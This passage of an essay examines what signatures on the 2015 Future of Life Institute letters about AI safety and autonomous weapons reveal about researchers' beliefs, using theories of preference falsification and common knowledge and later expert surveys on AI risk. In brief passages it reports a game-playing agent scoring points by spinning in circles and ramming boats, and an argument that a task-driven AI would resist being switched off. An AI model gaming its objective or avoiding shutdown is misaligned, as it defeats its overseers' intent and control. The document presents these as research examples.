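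Real signers fall somewhere between these cases. Goldman allows that a follower's opinion has value of its own if the follower hears the leader's reasons, considers objections the leader missed and still agrees. The researchers in San Juan had three days of talks and discussion to do that. Someone who signed online because Geoffrey Hinton's name was there probably did not do so, though they might have already thought about the question for years.

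Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agreed with Goldman that counting experts is often a bad idea, but rejected the general principle that dependent opinions add nothing, arguing that its formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle may be too strong because a person who is good at choosing whom to follow contributes some judgment by choosing. There is also experimental evidence that influence among signers need not destroy information. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, found that letting people share information within social groups changed their decisions to protest and led policy makers to make better choices. It therefore matters whether researchers shared their reasons with one another or only a list of names.

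Even a very long petition can fail to convey what its signers know. *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) models petitions aimed at a policy maker and shows that if each citizen's own information is too imprecise, no number of informed citizens can convey it, even when they and the policy maker want nearly the same thing. The model fits the July letter better, because that letter called for government action. The result is a reason not to treat the letter's 34,378 signatures as overwhelming evidence about its predictions, especially since most signers in the published counts were not AI researchers.

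### What signing cost in 2015

The main drawback of signing the January letter was being associated with alarmist newspaper coverage. A researcher who endorsed four cautious paragraphs might then have to explain to colleagues that they did not expect a robot uprising.

The letter was good publicity for the field. Signers joined a list headed by society presidents and laboratory directors, including Dietterich and Horvitz, which gave them some protection from colleagues' ridicule. Some must have signed partly as a favor, since the organizing committee included many well-connected researchers and it is awkward to refuse a colleague when you agree with the text. Musk's gift may also have encouraged researchers who hoped for a grant to sign, though signing was not an application for one.

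Signing the July letter carried different risks. Signers could annoy colleagues who worked on military projects, and perhaps the agencies that funded them, but most of the public would have considered opposing killer robots respectable.

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, modeled this kind of choice to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. He distinguished a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the public preference they show to others. *Preference falsification* is showing a public preference that differs from the private one. In his model, people choose a public position by adding up its effects on their reputation and their sense of integrity. The reputation they gain grows with the number of people already on that side, while their sense of integrity suffers more the further the position is from what they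 really think. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny.

The January letter's mild wording was so close to most researchers' private opinions that a small social reward was enough to get them to sign. An opponent of a weapons ban would have had to compromise their integrity much more to sign the July letter. Kuran's model does not fit perfectly, because he assumed that people who support neither side earn no reputation, whereas a researcher in 2015 could ignore both letters with few consequences.

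Preference falsification can also lead people to hide their support for a cause or to exaggerate it. Kuran recalls that in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Many Iranians had been hiding their opposition. But as the Shah weakened, some of his supporters also went over to Khomeini's camp, with the most committed holding out longest. A fast-growing list of signatories could likewise include researchers who had stopped hiding their worries and others who signed because it had become fashionable to seem concerned.

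### Early and late signatures

Signing became easier as the list grew. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic account of this effect in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds running from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot stops at one person, even though the crowd is almost identical.

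Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", and this applies to the letters. FLI had over 70 names on the day of release, so anyone willing to sign only after a few dozen colleagues had done so could sign at once. If a single unknown professor had sent the same text to the same researchers, with the same opinions, it might have gathered a handful of names and been forgotten.

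People's thresholds for signing differ for reasons other than belief. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to join a strike before joining themselves, and a graduate student in AI had similar reasons to be careful. It must also have mattered who had already signed, since one signature from the president of AAAI probably reassured more people than fifty from strangers.

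An early signature should therefore reveal more than a late one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of the worried and 10% of the rest would sign when the list is nearly empty. A signature then raises the chance that the signer is worried from 10% to 25%. Once the list is long and distinguished, the shares might be 90% and 60%, as for the mild letter, and a signature would raise the chance only to 14%.

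The earliest January signers, however, do not fit this pattern neatly. They had already chosen to attend a meeting about AI's future, and nearly all their colleagues there were signing, so it may have taken more nerve to refuse. Researchers who signed alone, outside the conference, before any famous names were public would be a better test. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio might be such cases, if they signed early enough.

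### Belief, intention and respectability

A list of signatures can be evidence of what signers believe, what they intend to do, or what has become respectable to say. The January list was weak evidence that signers feared superintelligence. Neither list revealed much about what signers intended to do, because neither letter committed them to do anything themselves.

Asking signers directly can reveal more about their beliefs, but it has its own problems. In 2006, more than 650 people signed a statement in favor of raising the US minimum wage. When Klein and Dompe (2007) asked them to explain their thinking for *Reasons for Supporting the Minimum Wage*, 95 (fewer than 15%) took part. The questionnaire was not anonymous, so in Kuran's terms even those answers were public preferences.

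Respectability depends much more on who can see the list than on why each person signed. In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) studied *coordination problems*, in which each person wants to join in only if others do. He imagined two friends separated on a crowded bus when an acquaintance on the pavement invites both for a drink. Each will get off only if the other does. Even if both hear the invitation, one may stay on because he doesn't know that the other heard it. They need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Chwe's main point is that a public event can create common knowledge regardless of what its content teaches people.

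An open letter can do a lot to make a concern respectable even if its signatures reveal little about what the signers believe. An AI researcher in 2014 might have thought that safety deserved attention but kept quiet, expecting colleagues to sneer. If many did the same, each one's silence would have confirmed the others' fears. An anonymous survey could have measured their opinions better than the letter did, but few researchers would have assumed that their colleagues had read it. The letter's list of famous names was public and reported around the world, so a student could mention it to a supervisor who had probably already heard of it. The list would have had this effect even if half the famous people on it had signed as a favor.

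Chwe gave two examples of such effects in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (2015). Footbinding in China lasted over a thousand years and collapsed within a generation after families pledged in public not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, Eric Arias found that a radio drama against domestic violence did not significantly change the attitudes of people who heard it alone at home, but had an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. The Oaxaca result comes from one small community. The footbinding pledges were also much stronger than either letter, because they committed families to conduct that made it safer for others to follow, while no signer in 2015 promised to hire a safety researcher or accept a safety paper.

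The letter's mild wording may also have limited its effect. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025) that blunt statements generate common knowledge and polite euphemisms do not. "Potential pitfalls" is a polite phrase, so the letter could make it widely known that eminent researchers supported work on robust AI, but not that any of them feared extinction. But the headlines were blunter than the text, and may have made superintelligence easier to discuss by giving readers a mistaken idea of what the signers had said.

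If the January letter changed what was respectable, the clearest sign would be more people speaking up without a matching change in private opinion. Anonymous surveys would show about as much worry after the letter as before, while talks and papers on safety multiplied. Those who started speaking up should include graduate students and researchers without tenure, who had the most to lose from ridicule, and critics should have stopped claiming that no real expert took the subject seriously. A rise in papers alone would be weak evidence, because *Superintelligence* had appeared only months earlier, machine learning was improving quickly and Musk's money came at about the same time. It would be more convincing if researchers who received none of that money recalled keeping quiet until they saw the names.

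## What signatories said about why they signed

Only a handful of prominent signers seem to have explained publicly why they signed the January letter. Many more gave their views on superintelligence at about the same time, which allows a reasonable guess at their motives. Some wanted to protect the field's reputation. Others cared about nearer-term problems, or thought that even a small chance of disaster deserved a little research. A few expected machines smarter than people within decades and worried about it.

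### Defending the field

Bart Selman, who contributed to both the letter and the companion document, gave the fullest explanation. He told Popular Science that the purpose was to calm the hysteria about superintelligence while raising nearer concerns, such as the risk that a mortgage company's software might break the law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. He wanted research to ensure that systems with high-level goals "don't achieve their goals by something dramatically different than you could anticipate". He doubted that extra computing power would cause a sudden leap in intelligence, because many things computers can do in principle remain out of reach in practice. He thought "a few people" should study superintelligence, much as physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic catastrophe.

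Selman described the letter differently to the Canadian broadcaster CBC, saying it was meant to get AI researchers to pay more attention to safety. By that summer, according to MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, he and Stuart Russell had both become research advisors to MIRI. He may not have changed his mind, since he could advise MIRI while thinking that a few people should study the problem. But his advisory role would have been hard to predict from his remark in January that AI taking over was not a big worry.

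Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI, told *New Scientist* it was "very important that everybody knows that AI researchers are seriously thinking about these concerns". Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI similarly told *Popular Science* that the organizers had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people". Researchers could share this motive regardless of what they believed about superintelligence.

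Bloomberg reported in February 2015 that Oren Etzioni thought one-sided coverage of AI's supposed risks was impugning the field. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his argument that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". He thought a very capable computer would not necessarily have a will of its own. He may have seen a letter that called AI's potential benefits "huge" as a good answer to Musk.

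Etzioni did not soften his position afterwards. In 2016 he published an article denying that experts saw superintelligence as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, Metz (2018) reported that two years later Etzioni told a conference the worry was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

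Signing could also bring some credit. Three days after the release, the University of Washington publicized the signatures of two of its professors, Ryan Calo and Daniel Weld. It probably would not have done so if its press office had thought the letter embarrassing.

### Nearer problems

Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, the founders of the AI company Vicarious, were early signers. Musk said he had invested in Vicarious to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence". A reporter asked Phoenix what time and resources the company devoted to guarding against superintelligence. The reporter concluded from his answer that Vicarious "isn't doing anything about superintelligence" (*Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*, Popular Science, 2015).

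George did not think that signing the letter meant taking superintelligence seriously, so his signature does not look hypocritical. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World 'Thrive'*, George (2016) described the letter as a contribution to research topics "from legal frameworks for autonomous vehicles to verification algorithms". He called the apocalyptic scenarios in the media "a hyperbolic misrepresentation of actual risks". He imagined a robot that is told to dry up some spilled water and dries up the oceans too. He argued that any robot clever enough to do that would almost certainly be clever enough to understand why it would be a problem. He also thought researchers would have to give computers common sense before they reached even the first level of real AI. If he was right, making AI safe is part of making AI work, and Vicarious did not need a separate project for it.

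Toby Walsh was also concerned with nearer-term problems. In the World Economic Forum's *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* (2015), a reprint of his January article, he presented the letter as a response to the warnings from Musk and Hawking, but his example of the research it called for was how to make AI bring prosperity even to people it puts out of work. He considered climate change and the financial crisis more pressing than any threat from AI, and joked that researchers had spent the last 30 or 40 years predicting that human-level AI was 30 or 40 years away.

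Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, was harder to classify. Dietterich (2015) argued in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* that such an explosion "will not happen by accident" and would require people to build a very specific kind of system. The essay's full title also mentions how to prevent an explosion, so he evidently thought that somebody might try to create one.

### Small chances of disaster

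Yann LeCun was the best-known skeptic on the list. In November 2014 he attended a dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house where, according to Metz, the Facebook group tried to convince Musk that his fears were wrong. In early 2015 LeCun said that some people were asking what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from removing its own safeguards, and that most of them were not AI researchers or even computer scientists (quoted in Marginal Revolution).

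Slate Star Codex found a longer statement by LeCun that sounds quite different. He considered an AI uprising "very unlikely and very far in the future", but he still wanted people to consider the possibility and to work out safeguards and rules in advance. He compared this to the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which met before genetic engineering was widely used. He added, citing Yoshua Bengio, that "we have quite a bit of time". LeCun does not mention the letter here, but someone with this opinion could sign it sincerely without expecting a catastrophe.

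Eric Horvitz reasoned in much the same way. He told NPR that expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But he also said the stakes were high enough that even a small chance of such scenarios was "worth investing time and effort to be proactive". This is essentially the companion document's insurance argument.

In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, an interview with Knight (2016), Bengio said that machines improve themselves "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways", and joked that the field should be called artificial stupidity. When Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences, Bengio replied, "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things." He was more worried about military misuse, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over.

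According to *2015*, the Future of Life Institute's review of the year (Conn, 2015), LeCun, Horvitz and Etzioni also signed the July letter. They called for a ban on some weapons that seemed only years away, despite their doubts about superintelligence.

### Signers who expected more

Russell's reasons went well beyond those in the letter. On his website, which Slate Star Codex quotes, he argued that AI is likely to succeed, that unconstrained success "brings huge risks and huge benefits", and that researchers should ask what they can do now to improve the odds. He also reported that senior colleagues who had never publicly expressed concern were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". If he was right, some researchers who seemed calm were hiding their concern, which Timur Kuran called preference falsification. But Russell was campaigning for the cause and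 did not name these colleagues.

Russell's technical argument explains why points like George's did not reassure him. In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), he argues that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about some of those variables. For instance, if a car's objective includes only travel time, nothing in that objective prevents the car from braking hard enough to injure its passengers in order to save a second.

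George assumed that a robot that understood why people want to keep the oceans would leave them alone. According to Russell, the robot could understand this desire and still give it no weight, because its objective does not refer to it. Metz describes an OpenAI system that earned points in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. This example supports Russell's claim about incomplete objectives but does not refute George, because the system did not understand what its designers wanted.

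Shane Legg of DeepMind expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. He had argued in his doctoral dissertation that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power". According to Slate Star Codex, Legg and his co-founders also made an AI ethics board a condition of joining Google. That condition is much better evidence of concern than a signature, because it could have complicated the sale of their company.

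Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, flew to San Juan expecting objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead, he wrote in MIRI's account, he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". He was writing the day before a fundraising drive, so he had reason to be upbeat. Even so, the consensus he described was fairly weak, since Selman could have agreed that many challenges lay ahead without sharing Soares's opinion of what they were.

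### Whether the meeting changed minds

In her review of the year, Conn wrote that before the San Juan conference "relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety", but that by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". Because "AI researchers" refers to the whole field and "everyone" to the 80 or so people at the meeting, the comparison doesn't show that the conference changed people's minds.

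MIRI estimated that fewer than five people in the world were working full-time on AI alignment in mid-2014, and most of the participants at the meeting were among the early signers. But many of them had been thinking about safety for years. Selman had co-chaired AAAI's panel on long-term AI, and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London was writing a book on the singularity. The signers that CSER named on the day of release included Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who all studied the dangers of AI for a living.

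The statements by skeptical signers do not suggest that they had changed their minds either. Selman's comments to Popular Science after the meeting were close to what his AAAI panel had reported in 2009. Soares's surprise is some evidence that opinion had moved, but he may have expected too much hostility. Settling the matter would have required asking participants for their opinions before they arrived.

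The disagreement continued that December at a symposium during NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. LeCun said he did not want to talk about human-level intelligence because he did not know what it meant. He thought AI would lack the drives that make people harm each other, and saw no reason to give a machine an instinct for self-preservation. Legg called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized" and argued for preparing early. Conn, who reported the debate for FLI, concluded that many researchers "still aren't worried" but most now accepted the case for considering safety sooner rather than later.

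LeCun's remark about self-preservation conflicts with the companion document's argument that a machine with a task to finish would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if no one had built in an instinct for self-preservation. He had signed a letter recommending that document, but by December at least, he did not accept one of its main arguments about advanced AI.

### How a mild letter became a warning

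Reporters often attributed the companion document's most alarming topics to the letter. Agence France-Presse, in *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety* (2015), listed weapons that might kill indiscriminately and the loss of control over AI systems among "the concerns raised in the letter", but both come from the companion document. Other outlets added Musk's and Hawking's earlier remarks. Popular Science complained that the BBC and CNET stories quoted none of the researchers who had helped write the letter or the companion document.

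Sympathetic writers also made the letter sound more alarmed than it was. Slate Star Codex called it a "petition on AI risks". By contrast, Brustein (2023), in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, found the tone of the San Juan documents "predominantly upbeat".

The signers who complained mostly blamed journalists. Selman said that the popular press went for "this really extreme angle", and a year later George was still objecting to "media hype". But the organizers also contributed to that impression. When Musk announced his gift to FLI days after the letter's release, he talked about outcomes from which civilization might not recover. Popular Science then added a note to its article admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence. Krakovna had been alarmed by the coverage in January, but in December Conn said FLI was "honored" by the attention from outlets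 including the BBC and CNET.

### Scott Alexander's list

By May 2015 writers on both sides were collecting quotations from AI researchers. On Marginal Revolution, Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, answered Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates by quoting skeptical remarks from Etzioni, LeCun, Michael Littman of Brown University and Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, compiled a "counter-list" because he thought Naam had cherry-picked the quotations.

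Alexander required each researcher to have made strong public statements about extreme risk or an approaching leap in machine intelligence, and to be either a full professor at a good university with highly cited papers or a respected scientist at a big company. People from MIRI and FLI offered suggestions. The ten living researchers included at least three signers of the January letter: Russell, Legg and Shanahan.

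Not all ten were worried. David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, called the prospect of self-improving machines "incredibly dangerous", but Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and looked forward to it.

The list refutes the claim that no real expert took the danger seriously, since one good example is enough for that, but it cannot show how common the worry was. Alexander chose people for their opinions, so he could have found ten names whether half the field agreed with them or only one researcher in a hundred. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) made this point about collections of quotations in general. They can show that a worry is no longer fringe, but readers also need to know how many names there are in total. The Popular Science reporter's method was better in principle, because he chose researchers for their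 experience and not their published opinions, but he quoted only four, two of them from Vicarious.

Alexander also claimed that skeptics and believers wanted nearly the same thing. Both thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summed this up as agreement that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

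That fits Selman, LeCun and Horvitz, but it understates how much more the worried side wanted, since MIRI was planning to hire as fast as its funding allowed. Alexander himself conceded serious differences about urgency. Those differences depended mostly on whether researchers could deal with problems as they arose or whether AI might improve too suddenly for that. Signers of the January letter did not have to take a position on this question.

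### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun since 2015

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak openly about AI's risks. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* reports that in February 2024 he said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him that same year as putting his personal estimate of the existential threat at "more than 50 percent". The figures may be compatible, since the first covers only 20 years and was meant as advice to governments. Neither remark is about his views in 2015, so neither establishes whether he was already worried when he signed.

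In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled thinking that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". He was glad that some people studied AI safety but content to continue his own work, "somehow looking the other way". Reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book made him more aware of the danger, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

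Bengio's interviews from the time match his memory of having been complacent, which people who change their minds sometimes exaggerate. In 2018 he said he was "not concerned" by Musk's and Hawking's warnings and thought it "fine that some people study the question". One of his doctoral students, David Krueger, had argued earlier, in a comment under *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016), that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all "moved on this issue". If so, Bengio had probably become more comfortable with other people's safety research without becoming much more worried himself. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, which is also consistent with having been calm about it.

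Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* records that he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems, and that he said he probably would not have done so a year earlier. That May he told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2023), that "not just a few researchers but governments and the population" needed to take the dangers seriously, whereas Selman had thought in 2015 that a few researchers would be enough.

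LeCun's opinion has hardly changed. In February 2016 he wrote that an AI apocalypse was "extremely unlikely" and would take "many stupid engineering mistakes". Muehlhauser replied that he knew of nobody who feared the malevolent machine LeCun had in mind, and that the concern was about harmless-looking goals with harmful side effects. City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* reported that LeCun had said on Quora that an existential threat was not impossible, but that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". By March 2023 he was calling the alignment problem "ridiculously overblown", and in April he described the call for a pause as "a new wave of obscurantism".

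Signing the January letter therefore did not predict who would become worried. The three men's statements at the time would not have helped much either, because LeCun and Bengio sounded so alike that LeCun cited Bengio to support his claim that there was plenty of time. Their reasons for being calm were a better guide. Bengio was calm mainly because he thought human-level AI was far away, and faster progress removed that reason. LeCun also believed that engineers would decide machines' goals, and faster progress does not refute that. He had misjudged the pace too. Two weeks before DeepMind revealed in January 2016 that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, he said such a machine was unlikely to exist.

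The signature was a better guide to the signers' views on research. Bengio approved of other people's safety work long before he became frightened himself. LeCun said in 2023 that he favored regulating AI products but saw no point in regulating research and development. That fits with his signing a letter that asked only for more research.

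## What surveys found in the wider research community

The two lists of signatures show who agreed with the letters, but not how many researchers disagreed or never saw them. A survey starts from a fixed list of people, called a sampling frame, so readers can see how many received the questions, how many answered and how many of those disagreed. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, wrote in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that it is hard to tell a "loud minority" from "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg" from voiced opinion alone. Survey answers are also confidential, so they should be closer than signatures to what Timur Kuran called private preferences.

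### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Early polls led to an argument about what their numbers meant. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The overall response rate was about 31%, but it was 64% among people who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, so enthusiasts were overrepresented in the results. Bostrom cited the results in *Superintelligence*.

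Oren Etzioni thought they gave a false picture of the field. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, all researchers with long records of achievement, asking when we will achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 answers (a response rate of 41%). Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and in September he published the results as evidence that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

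Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni's reading counted one of the field's most worried researchers as unworried. They said the same data could have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

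They were right that a date is not a risk estimate, but they overstated their evidence. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe. That total combines a mildly bad outcome with the end of humanity. According to figures collected by Slate Star Codex, this group put the chance of an "on balance bad" outcome at 13% and of catastrophe at 8%. Müller and Bostrom's full sample put the chance of catastrophe at 18%, more than twice as high, which shows how much the choice of experts can change the estimate.

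Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. Grace, Dafoe and three colleagues had already collected better data in a larger survey, which they finished in June but did not publish until the following May.

### What machine learning researchers thought in 2016

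For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, the team left the subject out of the invitation and paid respondents. FLI helped pay for the survey.

A 21% response rate still leaves a lot of room for error. Of those who answered, 48% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The true share would be 10% if every non-respondent disagreed and 89% if they all agreed, though neither extreme is plausible. Grace and colleagues looked up a sample of non-respondents and found that they came from much the same regions as respondents but had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6).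 The survey therefore somewhat underrepresents the senior researchers who headed the January list. This probably did not distort the results much, because seniority did not predict when respondents expected human-level AI.

The survey defined AI safety research as work aimed primarily at minimizing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Its examples included formal verification, making algorithms easier to interpret, policy research and "long-term existential risks". 48% of respondents wanted this research to have a higher priority, 41% thought its current priority was about right, and 11 or 12% wanted a lower one. The definition was nearly as broad as the January letter, so a researcher who cared about verification but dismissed superintelligence could easily answer "more".

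For a separate, much more specific set of questions, respondents read Russell's argument about incomplete objectives, which he sums up as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then judged the problem's importance and the value of working on it.

| Is this an important problem? | Share | How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
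| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

Seventy percent thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems. AI Impacts described the results as "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. Scott Alexander concluded on Slate Star Codex that many experts accepted the arguments but very few considered the matter an emergency, which fits the right-hand side of the table better. He disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, but his reading was less favorable to their shared cause than hers.

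Some of those who answered "less valuable" may still have wanted more work on the problem. They were comparing it with everything else in AI, and a researcher could rank it below computer vision while thinking that a handful of full-time specialists was too few. The answers resemble the views Eric Horvitz, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio expressed in 2015. All three thought the subject deserved some attention but were not alarmed. Signers like them were fairly typical of their field.

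### Whether support for safety research grew

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 (17%) responded, and 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. That is 20 points more than in 2016, but it is uncertain how much opinion changed, because the two surveys defined AI safety differently. The 2016 definition excluded work done mainly to improve capabilities, and it mentioned existential risks. Either feature might have put off some researchers who would have answered "more" under another definition.

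Later surveys used the 2016 definition again. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the results from three years. The samples are smaller than the full survey samples because each respondent saw only some of the questions.

| Year | People who answered | Wanted safety research prioritized more |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
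| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

Support rose between 2016 and 2022 among the kind of researchers who answer these surveys. The increase is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the figures do not show whether support had already risen by 2019. In 2023, half the respondents saw an extra example of safety research, about reducing bias in AI models, and it made no detectable difference. This is some evidence that the 2019 wording did not cause the whole increase.

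The survey question was whether safety research should have a higher priority than it had at the time. Because the field was growing, a researcher who answered "more" in 2023 was asking for more than one who gave the same answer in 2016.

Respondents also took Russell's argument more seriously in 2023, when 54% called the problem it describes very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39%. But they still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems.

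These survey results do not show that the January letter changed anyone's private opinion. The first survey to ask these questions began nearly 16 months after the letter's release, so there is no earlier result to compare it with.

### Opposition to weapons work

The July letter claimed that most AI researchers had no interest in building AI weapons, but its drafters offered no evidence. Four years later, Zhang and colleagues found that 58% of their respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. This supports the letter's claim quite well, since the figure excludes milder opposition. The respondents were less opposed to other military uses of AI, particularly logistics. The letter had made a similar distinction, approving of AI that makes battlefields safer for people.

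Opinion may have been different in 2015. By 2019 researchers had heard years of campaigning against killer robots, and Google employees had publicly protested against their company's work for the Pentagon. The survey also asked about what researchers should work on, while the letter called for a ban. A researcher could refuse to build such weapons and still think that no government would obey a treaty against them, or disagree with the letter's prediction that an arms race was "virtually inevitable".

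Zhang and colleagues also asked what researchers would do if their own organization decided to work on such weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign. Saying so still did not commit them to doing it. The figure combines resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier to do and to take back. Most respondents probably did not expect to face the choice, since 82% of respondents to the 2016 survey, which drew on the same two conferences, worked in academia. The answers are good evidence of disapproval, but predicting resignations would require a record of what researchers did when their employers took on military work.

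### The large surveys since 2022

Public discussion of AI changed greatly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed authors from six publication venues in autumn 2023 and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction, and 38% put the chance at 10% or more. The median was the same as in 2016, while support for safety research had grown by about 20 points, so many researchers evidently wanted more safety research for reasons other than a rising fear of extinction.

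Tom Dietterich, who signed the January letter as AAAI's president, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that questions framed this way inherently promote the idea that AI is an existential threat.

Grace defended the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% when asked about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers were much more likely to take the survey, but it doesn't address Dietterich's complaint about the questions.

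Some evidence supports him on that point, including some from the survey team. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less sensitive to wording than college graduates, but it affects their answers too. In 2016, respondents put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every *task* within 45 years, but on machines being able to do every *job* only within 122 years, although the two events are nearly the same. The 5% figure is therefore strong evidence that many researchers do not rule out extinction, but weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

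A 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and others, which Grace and colleagues cite, had less alarming results. Respondents said whether they agreed with a statement instead of estimating a probability. 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part.

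In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London carried out a larger survey, which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered. The team wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" represented AI researchers (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title question of her piece *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* in its subtitle, "Our survey suggests not".

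AI Impacts replied that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, reported no effort to measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. Grace was criticizing a rival, but the low response rate is a serious weakness that a larger sample does not fix.

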